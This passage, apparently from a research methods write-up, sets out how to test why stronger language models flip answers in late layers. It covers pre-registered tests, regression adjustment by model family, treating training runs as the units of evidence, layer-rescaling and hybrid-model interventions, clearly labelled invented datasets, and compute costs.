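The researcher should choose the items, answer tokens, readouts and relative reference depth before running the main experiment. Counting flips only on items that every model answers correctly, as suggested earlier to address differences in difficulty, would exclude every flip from right to wrong, so it is better to report both that count and the count for the full set.

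If a researcher tested all 30 cells in the table of predictions at the usual 5 percent level and no model truly differed, one or two would appear significant on average. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) recommends naming a small set of main tests in advance, correcting for their number, and treating the rest as exploratory. One main test for each explanation would be reasonable here.

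### Adjust for each proposed cause

The next step is to see whether the link between accuracy and flips survives once the models are equal on a proposed cause. For model $i$ in family $f$, let $F_i$ be its late flip rate, $A_i$ its accuracy and $C_i$ the proposed cause, such as the relative length of its late writes. The regression is

$$F_i = \alpha_f + \beta A_i + \gamma C_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

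where $\alpha_f$ is the family's baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The researcher first fits it without $C_i$, so that $\beta$ is the rise in flips for each extra point of accuracy within a family. If adding $C_i$ brings $\beta$ close to zero, that cause could account for the link. If $\beta$ hardly changes, it probably doesn't.

The family baseline matters because families differ for reasons unrelated to capability. *Who Flips?* (2026) measured how often models change their final answers when given a counterargument. Within a family, larger models changed less often, but Llama-3.3-70B changed nearly twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Families can also respond in opposite ways to the same training. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse a preference, and both reached 100 percent accuracy. The last point at which the internal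 preference disagreed with the output moved later in Qwen, from 52 to 64 percent of the depth, but earlier in Llama, from 44 to 41 percent.

The adjustment can also be made prompt by prompt. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) added suggestions such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the original answer's lead, so they compared 13 model versions on questions with similar leads. The suggestions pushed instruct models at least as much as base models, but instruct models switched less often, mainly because post-training had multiplied their leads by roughly 2 to 20.

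The same reasoning applies to late flips, with late writes in place of the user's suggestion. Yao and colleagues also found that size added little to the leads of base models.

Adjusting for both the late shift and the reference margin on the same prompts would give a false result. Together they determine whether each prompt flips, so the adjustment would remove the link with accuracy whichever explanation was right. Measuring the length of the writes on separate, ordinary text avoids this.

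### Count training runs, not prompts

Lin argues that in a comparison of several models, each model is one unit of evidence. Testing more prompts measures each model's flip rate more precisely, but it doesn't show what another training run would have produced.

Suppose two models each flip on about 20 percent of 10,000 prompts, and their flip rates differ by 6 points. If we count only the variation between prompts, that difference is more than ten times its standard error. But if the flip rate varied across repeated runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference would be only about one standard error, and chance could easily explain it.

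Training runs that use the same recipe can differ considerably on individual items. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and data order. Overall accuracy was mostly consistent, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. But two runs typically agreed on individual answers with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. With four equally popular options, that means choosing the same answer on about 62 percent of questions.

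Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of one model don't count as new pretraining runs. The 13 versions in the study by Yao and colleagues come from five lineages, but two of these start from the same Llama 3.1 base, so the study covers only four pretraining runs. Even models from different developers are not fully independent. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that they often train on similar web data, and that newer models may train on text generated by older ones.

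Biologists face the same problem with related species, and *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) shows that shared ancestry can reduce the effective sample to a single species in extreme cases. If the flip rates of twelve models had pairwise correlations of 0.5, their average would be about as precise as an average over two unrelated models. But shared ancestry helps when comparing relatives, because whatever they have in common cancels out.

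Lin suggests using about 20 models for a regression that nests prompts within models, and considers results from fewer than five models essentially descriptive. The families in the table provide about 22 base models, excluding the smallest Pythia sizes, which are too weak for most tasks. Only nine of these have both pretraining checkpoints and every stage of post-training. There are therefore just enough models to study size and accuracy, but few for studying post-training.

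### Intervene

If a cause still appears to matter after adjustment, the researcher should test it with an intervention. To test the confidence and training explanations, the researcher reduces the size of the later layers' writes in the stronger model. To test the settling explanation, the researcher makes the same reduction for settled and unsettled answers with similar margins.

These interventions should cover groups of layers as well as single ones. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) tried to change answers affected by sign errors in mathematics. In Gemma-3-27B, steering the most effective single layer changed 18 of 215 answers. Steering two layers together changed 33 of 84 answers in one set of problems and 33 of 61 in another. Steering in a random direction changed none, and would be a useful control in the flip experiment too.

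To test whether post-training causes the flips, the researcher can build a hybrid from the lower layers of the base model and the upper layers of its instruct version, and then the reverse. Laubrock used such hybrids on two models with checkpoints from each training stage. The change in authorship judgments appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and Laubrock used the hybrids to trace it to weights in the early layers. Replacing only the late layers could therefore miss the cause of a late flip, so the researcher should vary the layer at which the two models are joined.

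### An invented dataset

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher tests twelve separately trained base models, four from each of three families. Each row below averages a group of three models, one from each family, and every family shows the same pattern. Both lenses and the transplants confirm the flips, and reference margins are similar in all four groups.

| Group | Accuracy | Settled answers | Late-write ratio on ordinary text | Late flips |
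|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0.4 | 10% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 0.4 | 10% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 0.6 | 16% |
| D | 70% | 70% | 0.6 | 16% |

Without adjustment, the flip rate rises by 3 points for every 10 points of accuracy. Adjusting for the share of settled answers increases this to 6 points, because groups A and C have the same share but differ by 10 points in accuracy and 6 points in flip rate, as do B and D. Adjusting for the write ratio removes the link between accuracy and flip rate, because A and B flip equally often at different accuracies, as do C and D.

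The researcher then shortens the late writes in C and D by a third, lowering their ratio to 0.4. The flip rate in C and D falls to 10 percent, the same as in A and B. This result favours the training explanation, because the late writes were longer even on ordinary text and their extra length accounts for the extra flips. The researcher would still need paired training runs to show that a particular training method lengthened them.

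In a second hypothetical result, the strongest models flip on 20 percent of prompts and the weakest on 10 percent. The strongest models have longer late writes and more near-ties at the reference layer. The researcher shortens their writes to match those of the weakest models, reweights the prompts so that the margins match, and then makes both changes together.

| Late writes of the strongest models | Reference margins | Late flips |
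|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unmatched | 20% |
| Shortened | Unmatched | 16% |
| Unchanged | Matched | 15% |
| Shortened | Matched | 10% |

The two changes together close the 10-point gap, but neither does so alone, so the confidence and training explanations would both be partly right. How much of the gap each change removes depends on the order. Shortening the writes removes 4 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, while matching the margins removes 5 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second. The researcher should report both orders instead of giving each cause a single percentage.

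### What adjustment cannot show

The first invented dataset also fits exactly an account in which write length plays no part. In this account, the flip rate rises by 6 points for every 10 points of accuracy and falls by 3 points for every 10 points of settled answers. Group B would then gain 6 points over A from its accuracy and lose 6 from its settled answers, leaving both at 10 percent. The same rule gives 16 percent for C and D. The regression can't distinguish between the two accounts, and only the shortening experiment supports the first over the second. More models would help only if their accuracy, settling and write length varied more independently.

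Real models rarely differ in only one way. To make Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues trained version 1.0 on 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion more for the 70B model. They also added images and audio and lengthened the context window fourfold. If version 1.5 flipped more predictions than version 1.0, the cause could be higher accuracy, the new data or any of the other changes.

A proposed cause may also be a consequence of capability. A training method may lengthen the late writes, which makes a model both more accurate and more likely to flip, or a model that learns more may make more late corrections, which lengthens its writes. Adjusting for write length would remove the link between accuracy and flips in both cases, so it could show how the flips come about but not what lengthened the writes.

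Measurement noise causes the opposite problem. If the researcher measures write length or settling imprecisely, adjusting for it will leave some of the link in place even when that cause explains all of it.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of capability too, because it can stop changing while the middle layers are still changing. When Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in five ways, accuracy had levelled off in all five versions by step 30, but the versions' mid-layer preferences for wrong answers kept diverging.

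### When to abandon an explanation

Some results should lead a researcher to give up the hypothesis or one of its explanations:

- The hypothesis about stronger models: across enough independent runs, the flip rate doesn't rise with accuracy, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise worth explaining.
- Confidence: the stronger model still flips more at matched margins, and its late writes push no harder towards the rival.
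- Earlier settling: on questions that only the stronger model has settled by the reference layer, it flips no more often than the weaker one.
- Training that uses every layer: the stronger model's late writes are no longer than the weaker model's on ordinary text, relative to the stream, or training changes that lengthen them don't add flips.
- Post-training: the link between accuracy and flips is just as strong among base models.
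- Readout error: the extra flips appear under both lenses, and transplanted states still favour the earlier answer.

A non-significant result isn't enough to conclude that there is no effect, because with nine models the estimate may be too uncertain to rule out a large one.

### What existing models can show

Most of this design needs no new training. Existing models are enough to check the readouts, compare sizes and post-training stages, measure the late writes, and run the rescaling and layer-swapping experiments. The PolyPythias runs can also show how much flip rates vary by chance, at least in small models on easy questions. Together, these tests could rule out several explanations, but they can't establish that a training method caused the extra flips.

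Full paired runs would be expensive at a realistic size. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Three pairs, or six runs, would cost $16.5 million.

Branching from a public checkpoint takes much less compute. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) started from OLMo 2 1B at the end of its main pretraining, with its saved optimizer state, and used the same post-training settings for a treated model and a control. A researcher could add layer dropout or an early-exit loss to one branch in the same way. However, both branches would share one pretraining run, and their layers would already have specialized before the split. If the flip rate didn't change, the dropout or early-exit loss might still have an effect when used from the start of pretraining.
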